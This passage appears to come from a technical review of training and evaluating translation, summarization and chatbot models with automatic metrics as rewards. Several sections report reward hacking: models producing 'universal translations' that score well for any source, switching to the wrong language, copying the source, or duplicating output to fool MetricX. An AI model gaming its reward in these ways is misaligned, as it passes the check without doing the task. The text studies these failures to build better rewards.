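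Factual accuracy is harder to protect in this way, because readers can't spot a false statement without checking the source. The mixed network of Paulus and colleagues had the best ratings, but one of its summaries described Button as someone's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", a claim that does not appear in the article. ROUGE gives credit for words that match the reference summary, and the raters scored readability and relevance but did not score accuracy separately.

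Some recent captioning research rewards accuracy directly. *CCCaption* (2026) represents the image and the caption as two sets of basic facts. One score is the share of the image's facts that the caption covers, and the other is the share of the caption's facts that the image supports. A caption that mentions an object missing from the image loses points even if the reference captions contain the same word. Neither score measures grammar, so fluent wording has to come from the model's earlier training or from another part of the reward.

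## Replacing hand-written metrics with learned ones

Researchers fixed the ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE rewards one missing property at a time. A metric trained on human ratings might cover all these properties at once, because raters mark down a broken sentence or a false claim without a rule for it. If such a metric is closer to human judgment, it should also be a safer training target. Small human evaluations in 2019 and 2021 modestly supported this idea. Later experiments produced failures that BLEU would have caught, including a system that wrote most of its translations in the wrong language.

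### Training a metric on human ratings

The annual WMT contests have left behind a large stock of translations with human scores. To build a learned metric, researchers take a language network that already knows ordinary text and train it further to predict these scores. If $x$ is the source, $y$ the translation, $r$ the reference and $h$ the human rating, they typically choose the network's weights $\phi$ to minimize

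$$\sum_i \big(m_\phi(x_i, y_i, r_i) - h_i\big)^2$$

where $m_\phi$ is the metric's score. BLEURT reads only the translation and the reference, while COMET reads the source as well.

*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) describes how BLEURT's developers trained it in two stages. They first trained BERT, a language model from Google, on artificial data to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU, the metric BLEURT was supposed to improve on. They then tuned it on human ratings from the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019.

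MetricX starts from mT5, a language model trained on text in 101 languages. MetricX predicts a score on the MQM scale, on which professional translators add up penalties for errors. Scores range from 0 for a perfect translation to −25 for the worst, though some papers leave out the minus sign.

A learned metric can in principle learn that "did not call off" means the same as "was not cancelled", and that a missing "not" is a serious error. But the sum above includes only translations that people have rated, and most of these came from contest entries by teams who were trying to translate well. The sum therefore doesn't limit the score the metric can give to a text unlike any of those translations. BLEU, by contrast, can't give a high score to a text that shares no words with the reference.

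### Scoring without a reference

*Quality estimation* is the task of scoring a translation using only its source, without a reference. The training works the same way, except that the network is not given the reference $r$. CometKiwi, a quality-estimation model related to COMET, has 550 million parameters, which is small by current standards. MetricX is a hybrid that can score translations with or without a reference.

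Gehrmann notes that metrics that don't use a reference have improved a great deal but still trail those that do. The gap can't be large for every kind of system, since the largest version of CometKiwi, which uses no reference, ranked first of 13 metrics when Shayegh and colleagues compared them on real WMT systems. Scoring without a reference, known as quality estimation, also lets engineers train on text in a single language. For languages such as Kannada or Xhosa, where translated text is scarce, this may be the only way to get enough training material.

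### Semantic similarity as a reward

In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) tested a learned reward that used no human ratings. They trained a small network on 16.77 million pairs of paraphrases so that sentences with the same meaning got similar vectors. The network averages the vectors of a sentence's word fragments, and the similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their averages.

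An average doesn't depend on word order, so a scrambled sentence gets the same similarity score as the original. The researchers protected fluency by mixing in likelihood training, with a weight of 0.2 or 0.3. When they used similarity alone in early experiments, systems wrote long sentences and repeated words. A penalty on long output then made the sentences too short. They settled on a penalty for any difference in length, and called the combined reward SimiLe:

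$$\mathrm{SimiLe}(r,h) = \Big(e^{\,1-\max(|r|,|h|)/\min(|r|,|h|)}\Big)^{\alpha}\,\mathrm{SIM}(r,h)$$

Here $h$ is the translation, $|r|$ and $|h|$ are the lengths of the reference and the translation, SIM is the cosine, and $\alpha$ is 0.25 or 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.25$, a translation of 25 word fragments loses 6% of its score against a reference of 20.

"Beyond BLEU" (Wieting et al., 2019) trained systems on likelihood, then fine-tuned them with minimum-risk training on either BLEU or SimiLe. Translators rated 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 for how well each conveyed the information in the reference.

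| Into English from | BLEU: likelihood | BLEU-trained | SimiLe-trained | Rating: likelihood | BLEU-trained | SimiLe-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 17.02 | 17.29 | 17.51 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German | 27.52 | 27.95 | 28.28 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Russian | 17.92 | 17.92 | 18.23 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.47 | 15.00 | 15.28 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

The SimiLe-trained systems got the highest ratings in three of the four languages. Their lead over the BLEU-trained systems was significant for German and Russian and just missed significance for Czech. Their improvement over plain likelihood training was significant only for Russian. All the systems were weak, with average ratings near 1 out of 5, because the researchers had trained each one on fewer than 300,000 sentence pairs.

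Training on SimiLe also raised BLEU more than training on BLEU did, which suggests that part of SimiLe's advantage did not come from being closer to human judgment. When Wieting and colleagues compared pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence, the two candidates received different SimiLe scores 99.0% of the time and different BLEU scores 85.1% of the time. Minimum-risk training learns only from differences between candidates' scores, so SimiLe provided a training signal for more pairs. This helped narrow the surrogate gap and may have indirectly benefited readers.

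On Turkish, the SimiLe-trained system had the best BLEU and semantic similarity scores, but its translations got significantly lower ratings than those of either rival. Its output was often repetitive. For "We are talking about the 21st century: servants", it produced "In the 21st century, the 21st century is servants". Wieting and colleagues suspect that SimiLe needs a reasonably good system to start from.

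### Training on BLEURT

Shu and colleagues used BLEURT, a metric learned from human ratings. For each source, they took ten candidates from beam search and picked the ones with the highest and lowest BLEURT scores. They then trained the model to score the best candidate above the worst by a set margin. Using only two candidates saves memory, which matters when the metric is a large network.

The table compares the systems before and after training on BLEURT. Three crowd workers judged each pair of translations, and the last column gives the share of sentences for which a majority found one system's translation more adequate.

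| Into English from | BLEU | BLEURT | More adequate: after, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 → 28.94 | 0.167 → 0.195 | 21%, 19% |
| Russian | 34.20 → 33.07 | 0.086 → 0.155 | 26%, 19% |
| Japanese | 28.81 → 20.75 | 0.154 → 0.202 | 26%, 29% |

The largest BLEURT gain in Shu and colleagues' results was 0.069, about a seventh of the standard deviation of scores for individual translations (0.48). They describe the gains as large, at up to 80% in relative terms, but a percentage increase means little because BLEURT's scale has no natural zero.

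They conclude that the BLEURT-trained systems tended to be more adequate and to leave out less of the source, but the evidence for this is weak. Across the three languages, raters found the new translations more adequate on 24% of sentences and less adequate on 22%. For coverage, which measures how much of the meaning survives, the shares were 23% and 17%. With 50 sentences per language, a sign test on the coverage votes gives a $p$-value of about 0.3. Systems trained on a smoothed version of BLEU did at least as well on adequacy against the same baseline, with 26% better and 16% worse.

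The Japanese result is more informative. BLEU fell by 8 points, and turning the old translation into the new one took about 12 word changes on average, in sentences of about 26 words. Yet raters were almost evenly split between the two versions. The margin of error, about 21 percentage points either way, is large enough to hide a moderate decline in quality but not a collapse. Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU fell. They judged 25 better than the old versions, 10 about the same and 5 worse. A large drop in BLEU is therefore not enough to show that translations have become worse.

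One weakness they noticed was that BLEURT sometimes gave very different scores to translations that differed only in a rare word, such as a basketball player's surname.

### Translations that fit any source

Two years later, *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) put metrics to a stronger test by using each one to train translation systems with minimum-risk training. The test revealed a much worse weakness in BLEURT. Some systems trained on it learned to produce "universal" translations, which score well whatever the source sentence is. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes this output as absurd.

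A universal translation, a fixed text that scores higher than a system's usual output for every source, is especially easy to exploit in optimization because the system can raise its reward while ignoring the source. A system that exploits a flaw in BLEU still needs the source to predict which words the reference is likely to contain. BLEU can't have a universal translation, since no single sentence shares many word sequences with thousands of unrelated references.

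Shu and colleagues had found no such collapse with the same metric, though they used a different training method and stopped after one or two passes through the data.

### Output in the wrong language

Quality estimation also removes the reference, which is a strong clue about which language the output should be in. *Mending the Holes* (Liu et al., 2026) trained LLaMAX, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, using MetricX without references as the reward. The share of the model's output in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%.

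MetricX takes the source and the translation as input, but not the language the user asked for, so it can give good scores to text in the wrong language. In one test, the model had to translate an English sentence into Chinese. An English paraphrase scored −0.66, close to the perfect score of 0, and a Japanese translation scored −3.59. Paraphrasing preserves the meaning well and is easier than translating into a language the model handles poorly. Liu and colleagues also saw models repeat the source, which the metric treats as a perfect match.

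In a preliminary experiment, a much smaller model learned to exploit MetricX by writing every translation twice. MetricX can also accept a reference, which follows the translation in its input, so it treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first exactly. The larger models did not do this.

Liu and colleagues added two checks to the reward and called the result WALAR. The first is a program that identifies the language of the output. If the language is wrong, the translation gets −25, the lowest possible MetricX score.

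The other check compares the words of the source and the translation. A multilingual network represents each word as a vector, and the program links a source word to a translated word if each is similar enough to the other. With $|A|$ links, $m$ source words and $n$ translated words, precision is $|A|/n$ and recall is $|A|/m$. Their F1 score falls if the translation adds material, which lowers precision, or leaves something out, which lowers recall. The full reward for a translation in the right language is

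$$r(x,y) = \mathrm{MetricX}(x,y) + 20\cdot \mathrm{F1}(x,y')$$

where $y'$ is the translation without any passages in another language. The program removes these passages because copied source words would otherwise be easy to link and would earn a high F1.

The table shows the effect of each check. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that the model writes. Both scores are averages for translation from seven languages into many others. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts word fragments. xCOMET is another learned metric, and the researchers gave output in the wrong language the minimum xCOMET score.

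| Reward | Wrong language | Length | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| WALAR (both checks) | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

The language check fixed the obvious failure, but the output was still 27% longer than the references, partly because the model added information that was not in the source. BLEU fell below the starting model's score, while xCOMET rose. Someone who relied on xCOMET alone would have chosen this version over WALAR. Liu and colleagues distrusted the learned metrics, so they set the weight of 20 using spBLEU, a hand-written metric that could not have been inflated in the same way.

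Native speakers also compared WALAR's translations with those of the starting model. For Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred WALAR in 42% of cases and the starting model in 24%, and called the rest ties. For English into Kannada, they preferred WALAR in 51% of cases and the starting model in 10%. These results are good evidence that training on a learned metric can help when the reward also includes suitable checks. But they cover only two of the 1,414 language directions in the automatic evaluation, and they don't compare WALAR with other ways of improving the same model.

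### Two rewards of different sizes

The learned metric is not always the cause of wrong-language output. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to produce translations that were both accurate and easy to read. They added BLEURT to an automatic readability score and used GRPO, which compares each output with others from the same group. When they trained a Llama model to translate English into Chinese, the share of non-Chinese output rose from 14.7% to 68.7%.

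Here the model was exploiting the readability score. In a similar experiment with Japanese, an easy English sentence scored 0.99 for readability, while a real Japanese translation scored 0.40. BLEURT gave the translation a higher score, 0.69 against 0.57, but this gap was too small to offset the difference in readability.

Such an imbalance is worse than it looks under GRPO, which adds the rewards together before rescaling them. The reward that varies most within a group therefore dominates. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. The resulting advantage has a correlation of $5/5.1$, or 0.98, with the more variable reward and 0.20 with the other.

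Ichihara and colleagues rescale each of the $K$ rewards separately before adding them:

$$A_g = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i(y_g) - \mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}$$

Each of the two rewards in the example now has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. With this change, called MO-GRPO, 5.6% of the Llama model's output was not in Chinese, less than before training.

A direct penalty for non-Chinese output reduced it further, to 1.2% with ordinary GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, preferred both methods' translations to the original model's, by 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO. No people rated these translations, so the evidence for better quality comes from another model.

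Rescaling keeps one reward from dominating the other, but it can't correct a flaw that both rewards share. It would not have helped in the experiment that used only MetricX.

### When a metric scores translations that it selected

These failures are easy to see because the output is strange. A milder problem arises when researchers evaluate ordinary-looking translations with the same metric that influenced them. Pombal and colleagues call this *metric interference*. The influence can be direct, when a program uses the metric to choose among finished translations, or indirect, when developers use it to select training examples or as a reward for the system.

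The experiment on direct interference sampled 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence from Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters. Minimum Bayes risk decoding then picked the candidate with the best average score against the others. The table compares this with greedy decoding, which uses no metric.

| Selected by | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
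|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Selecting translations by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points but lowered BLEU by 4.25. The translations may have got worse in ways COMET didn't detect, but it is equally possible that they improved and matched the reference's wording less. Freitag and colleagues had made translations more natural and lost 6 BLEU points with no drop in quality, and Shu and colleagues saw a similar disagreement between BLEURT and BLEU. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred translations selected with learned metrics to those produced by greedy decoding.

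Pombal and colleagues compared the metrics' scores on individual sentences. Between the 7-billion-parameter model and a larger version, neither of which used a metric, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of sentences. Between greedy decoding and selection by COMET, they agreed on about 63%, but on another 33% COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET typically rose by almost 2 points.

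This comparison still depends on chrF, which matches characters and has the same bias toward the reference's wording as BLEU. The human scores from the 2024 WMT contest are better evidence. Pombal and colleagues compared a Tower-v2 entry that had used COMET for selection with four systems that had not. They did the same for GPT-4, which had not used COMET either. For the same advantage in human scores, Tower-v2 had a larger advantage in COMET than GPT-4 did. Across the contest, the automatic metrics ranked the Tower-v2 entry first in every language pair, but the human raters did not. COMET overestimated the entry's quality, though this doesn't show that the selection made the translations worse.

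### Evaluating with a second metric

The usual precaution is to optimize one metric and report another, but this works only if the two have different errors. COMET and BLEURT were both trained on WMT ratings, and their scores for individual sentences have a correlation of 0.75. When Pombal and colleagues selected translations by BLEURT, COMET scores were also too high relative to chrF, though by less than when they selected by COMET.

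The distortion is easy to miss in the averages because COMET fell slightly, from 87.22 to 87.06, though much less than one would expect from the drop in chrF. Without human ratings of these translations, we can't rule out that chrF scored them too low. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written metrics may be biased against translations selected in this way, and leave measuring that bias to future work.

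Filtering training data caused milder interference. A 2-billion-parameter model was trained on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by a quality-estimation metric. Each filter scored best on its own metric, but the CometKiwi filter improved every score in the comparison, including BLEU, which rose from 21.70 to 26.16. When such different metrics agree, the improvement is probably real, even if its exact size is uncertain.

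Selecting outputs with a language model judge can also make that judge's scores misleading. In Chinese-to-English translation, selection with Prometheus 2 raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

### Correcting the scores

Pombal and colleagues propose replacing the suspect COMET score with a prediction from other metrics. Their method, MintAdjust, needs no human ratings. It uses translations that COMET has not influenced to train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict a translation's COMET score from its chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores. For the selected translations, MintAdjust then reports the predicted score instead of the real one. If selection has raised COMET without raising the other metrics, the prediction stays low.

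The test covered every comparison between the Tower-v2 entry and another system in the 2024 WMT data for 11 language pairs. It measured soft pairwise accuracy, which is higher when a metric matches both the human ranking and the certainty of that ranking.

| Metric | All comparisons | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
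| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction gained a negligible 0.0001 over all comparisons and a small 0.007 against strong systems. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other contest entries reached 0.8656, but it was the best of 18 versions tried on the same test data, so its lead is probably partly luck.

COMET did better than any other single metric, even though the Tower-v2 team had used it to select the translations. Switching to MetricX would have made the evaluation slightly less accurate, and switching to chrF much less accurate. A metric inflated by interference can still be more informative than a poor one. MintAdjust also can't remove an error that all its inputs share, because the inputs would rise together and raise its prediction too.

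### Are reward models and metrics the same thing?

Chatbot developers train language models using reward models, which are networks that score text by predicting people's preferences. Gehrmann argues that reward models and learned metrics are essentially the same kind of model. Both take a generated text and return a score that should match human judgment, and both can rely on superficial features. Yet researchers in the two fields seldom read each other's work, and fewer than 10% of citations in Gehrmann's sample crossed from one field to the other.

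Gehrmann tested CometKiwi on a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to identify the better of two similar translations. For English into Chinese, it chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. For English into German, it scored 68% to GPT-4o's 61%. For translation into English, it scored 59%, far behind GPT-4o's 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. The benchmark's developers had called for more sophisticated methods without trying an existing translation metric, although this older one was already competitive in two of the four directions.

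A dedicated metric also did better than general language models in summarization. A model trained on human labels of whether an article supports its summary had a correlation of 0.59 with other such labels. None of the general models that Gehrmann prompted exceeded 0.50.

A metric usually measures one quality for one task, while a reward model for a chatbot has to score many tasks and also reflect its developer's policies, such as when to refuse a request. Two companies may want different answers, so their reward models can't share a single standard of accuracy. The size of a score difference also matters more in training than in evaluation. A metric that ranks every pair correctly is good enough for choosing the better system, but larger score differences produce larger policy gradient updates, so exaggerated differences distort the training.

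According to Gehrmann, metrics that compare meaning have significantly reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. The broken summaries that researchers got from optimizing ROUGE fit this claim, but the universal translations and the wrong-language output show that learned metrics also have serious flaws. Gehrmann accepts that a reward model nobody can exploit is probably impossible, and cites Goodhart's law as a reason to keep reward models separate from evaluation metrics. In Gehrmann's view, the two fields should share data and methods, but a team should not use its reward model for evaluation. Training a separate network for evaluation is only a partial solution if both learn from the same ratings, as COMET and BLEURT did.

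## When training on BLEU or ROUGE does help

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang and colleagues trained chatbots with BLEU instead of the usual reward model and got nearly as good results. This is the main evidence that a hand-written metric can still be a useful reward. But ordinary supervised training on the same references for as many steps did at least as well overall, so BLEU was not clearly a better way to learn from them.

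### BLEU and the preferences of chatbot users

Before training anything, Chang and colleagues checked how often BLEU matches human preferences. They took 889 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. The questions had no reference answers, so five strong language models each wrote one per question. BLEU gave the higher score to the answer the user had preferred in 74.2% of pairs. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the user's preference in 65.1%.

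A reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed with users on 76.7% of pairs, and one with 27 billion agreed on 77.6%. (The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger model, which is probably a slip, because the results section reports 77.6% alongside the other figures.) Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

This result is much better than earlier studies of single outputs would suggest, perhaps because chatbot answers can differ in obvious ways. For example, one user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer with the higher BLEU score labeled the two languages and gave the figure as 6.1 billion, as the reference did.

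Reference quality matters a great deal. Agreement was above 72% with a single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fell to 60.9%, worse than choosing by length, when the reference came from a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

### The training experiment

Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, that already had reference answers. People had written 45% of the references, and language models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. For each starting model, the researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They trained the model on these prompts for one pass with group relative policy optimization, sampling eight answers to each prompt and scoring them by BLEU against the single reference.

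They ran the same procedure with the 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of BLEU. They also used supervised training to maximize the likelihood of the references. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of chatbot questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
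| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward, 1,250 steps | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model, 1,250 steps | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training on BLEU gave the larger Qwen model almost 90% of the improvement that training with the reward model did, and gave the smaller one about 60%. A random reward did not meaningfully improve the larger model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains did not come from the training procedure alone.

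In the paper's main comparison, training on BLEU beats one pass of supervised training by 4.6 points on the larger Qwen model. But one supervised pass takes far fewer steps, because each step covers 32 different prompts, while a step of BLEU training covers eight answers to each of four prompts. When the number of steps was equal, supervised training was ahead by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and 3.9 on the smaller one, and level on Llama. Chang and colleagues note that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair. They also report no margins of error, so gaps of about a point mean little.

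All four benchmarks use another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, as the judge. More than a quarter of the prompts in the pool came from a collection of GPT-4 conversations, so training on BLEU may have taught the models a style that happens to score well with a related judge. The same objection applies to supervised training on these references.

### Human preferences and factual claims

Human raters are a partial check on the judge. Two of the paper's co-authors compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of the larger Qwen model on 120 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

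These percentages count ties in BLEU's favor, so two equally good models would both score above 50%. Outright preferences are less favorable to BLEU. The annotators preferred the reward-model-trained answer in 96 of their 240 judgments. At least one annotator called a tie on 57 of the 120 pairs, so they preferred the BLEU-trained answer in at most 87 judgments, and fewer if both called a tie on any pair. These results are consistent with the two models being roughly equal, but the evaluation is too small to establish that.

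Chang and colleagues also measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, a program that extracts claims from an answer and checks them against web search results. Its score combines the share of claims those results support with whether the answer contains enough supported claims.

| Questions | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
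| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model also had the highest share of supported claims on all three sets. This is encouraging for a metric that only matches words, but the checking is noisy. When asked about the world's oldest living person, the models gave three different birth dates for the same woman, and the checking program could not confirm any of them. The BLEU-trained model added that she had lived through several historical events, including the Great Depression, and such claims are easy to support. The program extracted the Great Depression claim twice, accepting it once and rejecting it once.

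### Other experiments with n-gram rewards

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who have a rival method, ran their own test of BLEU in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. They trained the same two Qwen models on 10,000 prompts with references written by GPT-4o-mini. The next table gives averages over five benchmarks. These only partly overlap with the four above, so the two sets of averages aren't comparable.

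| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| Random reward | 12.6 | 11.0 |
| BLEU reward | 31.6 | 23.8 |
| Supervised, same prompts | 36.3 | 26.7 |
| Reward model | 37.3 | 28.8 |
| Their own reward | 39.8 | 31.1 |

Training on BLEU again brought a large improvement, but it trailed both supervised training and the reward model by several points. One of the benchmarks, IFEval, uses a program, not a model, to check whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. The larger model's IFEval score rose from 24.7 to 39.5 with BLEU, compared with 42.3 for supervised training. Its average on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code rose slightly, from 74.9 to 75.8, so training on BLEU had not damaged its general abilities.

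The reward that Jiang and colleagues propose also matches words, but only selected ones. A language model lists the key points of the reference and picks out keywords for each, about 15% of the text in all. If $K_z^m$ is the sequence of keywords for point $m$ in the reference and $K_y^m$ the sequence found in the output, the content score over $M$ points is

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\mathrm{len}\big(\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\mathrm{len}(K_z^m),\ \mathrm{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

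where LCS is the longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L. An output that writes a list of four keywords twice gets 4/8, so repetition doesn't pay. The other half of the reward comes from small programs that check features such as length and formatting. The result suggests that BLEU's weakness lies partly in which words it counts. But Jiang and colleagues had more reason to tune their own reward than to tune BLEU, and a language model still has to choose the keywords.

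Other comparisons mostly favor learned rewards. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), small Qwen models that could already follow instructions did substantially worse when trained on ROUGE-L than when trained on either of two learned rewards, according to a model judge. For legal writing, *LexReward* (2026) reports that a ROUGE reward improved style, though less than a learned one did. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), a Llama model trained with a reward model scored about 13 points higher than the released BLEU-trained Llama, but the two models differed in more than their rewards, so the gap is weak evidence about BLEU itself.

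Researchers still use n-gram rewards where references are available. *RVLF* (2025) combines BLEU and ROUGE-L to train a system that translates sign language. *LambdaPO* (2026) adds ROUGE-L to the usual right-or-wrong reward for reasoning problems, so a solution that fails at the last step still earns some credit. But in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) reject BLEU as too superficial for training a model to write peer reviews, and instead use a learned measure of similarity to expert reviews.

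### Why BLEU worked better than in 2016 and 2017

Google's raters saw no improvement after reward training, and training on ROUGE alone made Paulus and colleagues' summaries much worse. Chang and colleagues credit their better result to stronger starting models, high-quality references and better training algorithms, though their experiments support some of these explanations more than others.

Part of the difference comes from what the experiments compared. The translation and summarization networks had already been trained on the references with likelihood, so any gain from the reward had to come on top of that training. The Qwen models had not, so much of their improvement could have come from any method that used the references. The Llama experiment is closer to the older design, because Chang and colleagues first trained that model with likelihood on all 50,000 prompts. Training on BLEU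 then added 3.1 points, and one more pass of likelihood training on the hard prompts added 4.1.

All three models had learned to write fluently from huge amounts of text, but they followed instructions poorly. Asked for headlines about bio-energy, the Qwen model, before further training, produced programming code with some Korean in it. Such severe errors lower both BLEU and any reader's opinion of the output, as they did in the weak Chinese–English system that Shen and colleagues improved.

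The results for different sets of prompts support the same conclusion. In runs on 1,000 prompts each, the larger Qwen model scored 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones, 38.8 with medium ones and 33.4 with the easiest, which was slightly below the untrained model. BLEU was therefore most useful where the model's answers were furthest from the reference. This may also explain why BLEU did less well for Jiang and colleagues, who chose their prompts at random. Fluency acquired beforehand plausibly protects a model from the broken sentences of 2017, but neither team tested this. Testing it would require training a less fluent model in the same way.

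More references improved BLEU's agreement with users but did not improve training. The table shows results for the larger Qwen model after training on the 1,000 hardest prompts with different references.

| References | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original (people and language models) | 45.3 |
| Five per prompt | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
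| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

References from the fairly weak Llama model worked almost as well as Claude's. Gemini was one of the strongest models on the list, yet its references brought almost no improvement. They averaged 670 tokens, while the model in training could write at most 512, so it usually incurred BLEU's penalty for short output. Chang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between a reference writer's agreement with users and the resulting model's score. They call the relationship moderately strong, but with only five writers, a correlation this large would often arise by chance.

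A metric that agreed with users more often also wasn't guaranteed to be a better training reward. The average of BLEU and the reward model's score agreed with users more often than either did alone, but training on that average gave 43.9, below the 45.3 from training on BLEU alone.

Having a reference does seem essential. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) tested a reward that measures word overlap with the user's instruction instead of a reference. An answer that only repeats the instruction gets a perfect score, and on two benchmarks the selected answers got worse as the number of samples to choose from grew.

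The main runs lasted 1,250 steps, and the model trained on only 1,000 hard prompts did just as well. Chang and colleagues did not train for much longer, so nobody knows whether quality would eventually fall, as it did when Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE from ever larger samples. Training also caused some drift that the reward did not encourage. The larger BLEU-trained Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", which appears in fewer than 1% of the references. The version trained with the reward model began 35% of its answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suspect that the training procedure amplifies tendencies already present in Qwen. They also credit better algorithms, but this is also conjecture because they did not compare their procedure with the older policy-gradient methods.

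**Long answers.** A stray fragment changes the score of a 500-word answer less than that of a 50-word summary, but under ROUGE, fragments can still raise the score of a long text, as they did for summaries. Under BLEU, once an answer is as long as the reference, extra text generally raises the score only if it matches the reference better than the existing text does, including in runs of up to four words. The choice of BLEU over ROUGE may therefore have mattered more than length. With five references, replacing BLEU with the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE-L lowered the score from 44.2 to 41.6, which fits this explanation but is only one comparison. No experiment varied answer length while keeping the task the same.

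### Mathematics and short answers

Chang and colleagues divided about 18,000 Chatbot Arena pairs by subject and found that BLEU agreed poorly with users' preferences on mathematics and reasoning. This is probably because BLEU measures word overlap, and equivalent answers such as "1/2" and "0.5" share no words. When the model had to write out its reasoning before answering general instructions, the model's average score fell from 45.3 to 38.6, although this run also used smaller batches and a higher length limit.

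Short factual answers cause a different problem. In *Med-U1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on medical questions and considered BLEU as the reward for open-ended ones. One reference answer was a full sentence giving the ratio of fetal to placental weight at term as about 6:1. The model answered "6:01", and its BLEU score was 0.01.

The main cause is the brevity penalty, not the odd way of writing the ratio. For a one-word answer and a 20-word reference, the penalty is $e^{1-20}$, so even "6:1" would score almost zero. A model trained on this reward would learn to pad its answers to the length of the reference.

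Zhang and colleagues replaced BLEU with the average of ROUGE-L and an exact-match score, and counted an answer as correct if this average passed a threshold. ROUGE-L has no brevity penalty, but it includes recall, so a bare "6:1" would still score below 0.2 against the full sentence. For such answers, most of the average therefore has to come from the exact-match score. After training, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.2 on ROUGE-L and 73.1 on exact match, up from 20.0 and 60.6. The model was trained to raise both scores, so these gains don't show how much better a doctor would find the answers.

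## Why optimization widens the gap between metric and intention

Training on a metric has improved text in some experiments and ruined it in others. This is partly because selecting outputs for high scores tends to favor those the metric overrates, so scores rise faster than quality. Whether quality also falls depends on how large the metric's errors can get and whether outputs must get worse to benefit from them.

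### Bounds and averages

A calibration theorem covers every predictor, so the limit on the excess metric loss keeps falling however hard engineers minimize the surrogate.

A metric's correlation with human ratings is measured only on outputs that people have already rated, but training changes which outputs the system writes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimization moves outputs toward kinds of text that were rare in a learned evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

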